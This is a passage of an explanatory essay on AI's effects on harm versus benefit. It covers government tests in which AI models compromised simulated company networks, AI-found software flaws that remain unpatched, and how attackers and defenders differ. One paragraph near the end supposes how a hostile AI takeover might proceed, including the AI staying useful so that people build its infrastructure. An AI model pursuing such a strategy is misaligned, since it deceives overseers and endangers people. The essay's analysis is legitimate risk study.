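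Mathematicians can build on the faster method immediately, but engineers may have to wait for a benefit, because the exponent describes only what happens as the tables get very large. If the new method took 10,000 × *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps and the schoolbook method took *n*<sup>3</sup>, the new method would be faster only for tables with more than about 215,000 rows. Harm from mathematics could arrive sooner. A fast way to factor large numbers would break a very common kind of encryption as soon as somebody ran it, and banks and governments would need years to replace that encryption everywhere.

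### Breaking into networks and repairing them

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest test so far, on a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April.

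Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start. Nobody was defending the network, so the test shows how quickly a model can attack when it meets no resistance. The AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its simulated networks lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts.

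In a real company somebody might, and defenders can use the same models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence. But defenders also need the flaws they find to be fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in software. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about one flaw in 23 had been fixed.

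The ratio may exaggerate the danger. Some of the reports may be recent, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). A rich company can also repair its software quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Volunteers who maintain a free program in their evenings can't make repairs that quickly. Once a repair exists, every hospital and school that uses the program still has to install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

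### Does an attacker wait less?

Some of Amodei's limits apply to harm as well as to benefit, but how tightly they apply depends on the harm.

| Limit | Curing a disease | Breaking into a network | Releasing a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | A single trial may last a year | Most systems respond within seconds | Laboratory work takes time |
| Missing data | Much of human biology is still unknown | An attacker can probe the network and learn from the replies | An attacker can't run a trial first |
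| Other people | Regulators and patients have to agree | Defenders may notice and shut the attacker out | Suppliers, police and health services may step in |

One argument is that attackers face fewer delays. Most of the rentosertib trial exists to protect patients from a useless or harmful drug, and a poisoner doesn't need such a trial. Attackers also don't need to get a licence or wait for a company to reorganise before they can start. They can also pick the weakest target. Suppose 50 hospitals each have a 5% chance of leaving a serious flaw open, independently of one another. An attacker who doesn't care which hospital to hit then has a 92% chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable.

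The opposite argument is that people resist harm. Almost everybody wants a cure for cancer, so patients volunteer for trials, investors pay and regulators hurry when a drug works very well. Attackers have to hide, which makes it harder to buy equipment or recruit help, and a failed attempt alerts the victims. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes materials, special equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can put checks on the supplies. They also note that programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Defenders gained from these programs because they know their own systems from the inside and can search them first.

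A takeover would meet the most resistance. A hostile machine could practise on simulated networks, but it couldn't rehearse a conflict with all of humanity, and people might react in ways it hadn't foreseen. If its plan required years of building factories and power stations, people would have years to notice, so it might do better to stay useful and let people build them.

However, resistance works only where defenders are ready, and many must first adopt new tools. The slow adoption that delays the benefits of AI therefore delays the defences too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and they doubt that the American government is good at the patient work of protecting them. They would still rather invest in that work than rely on restricting AI models, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only months. The AI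 Security Institute found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. A hospital that takes a year to install new security software would still be exposed when the downloadable models caught up.
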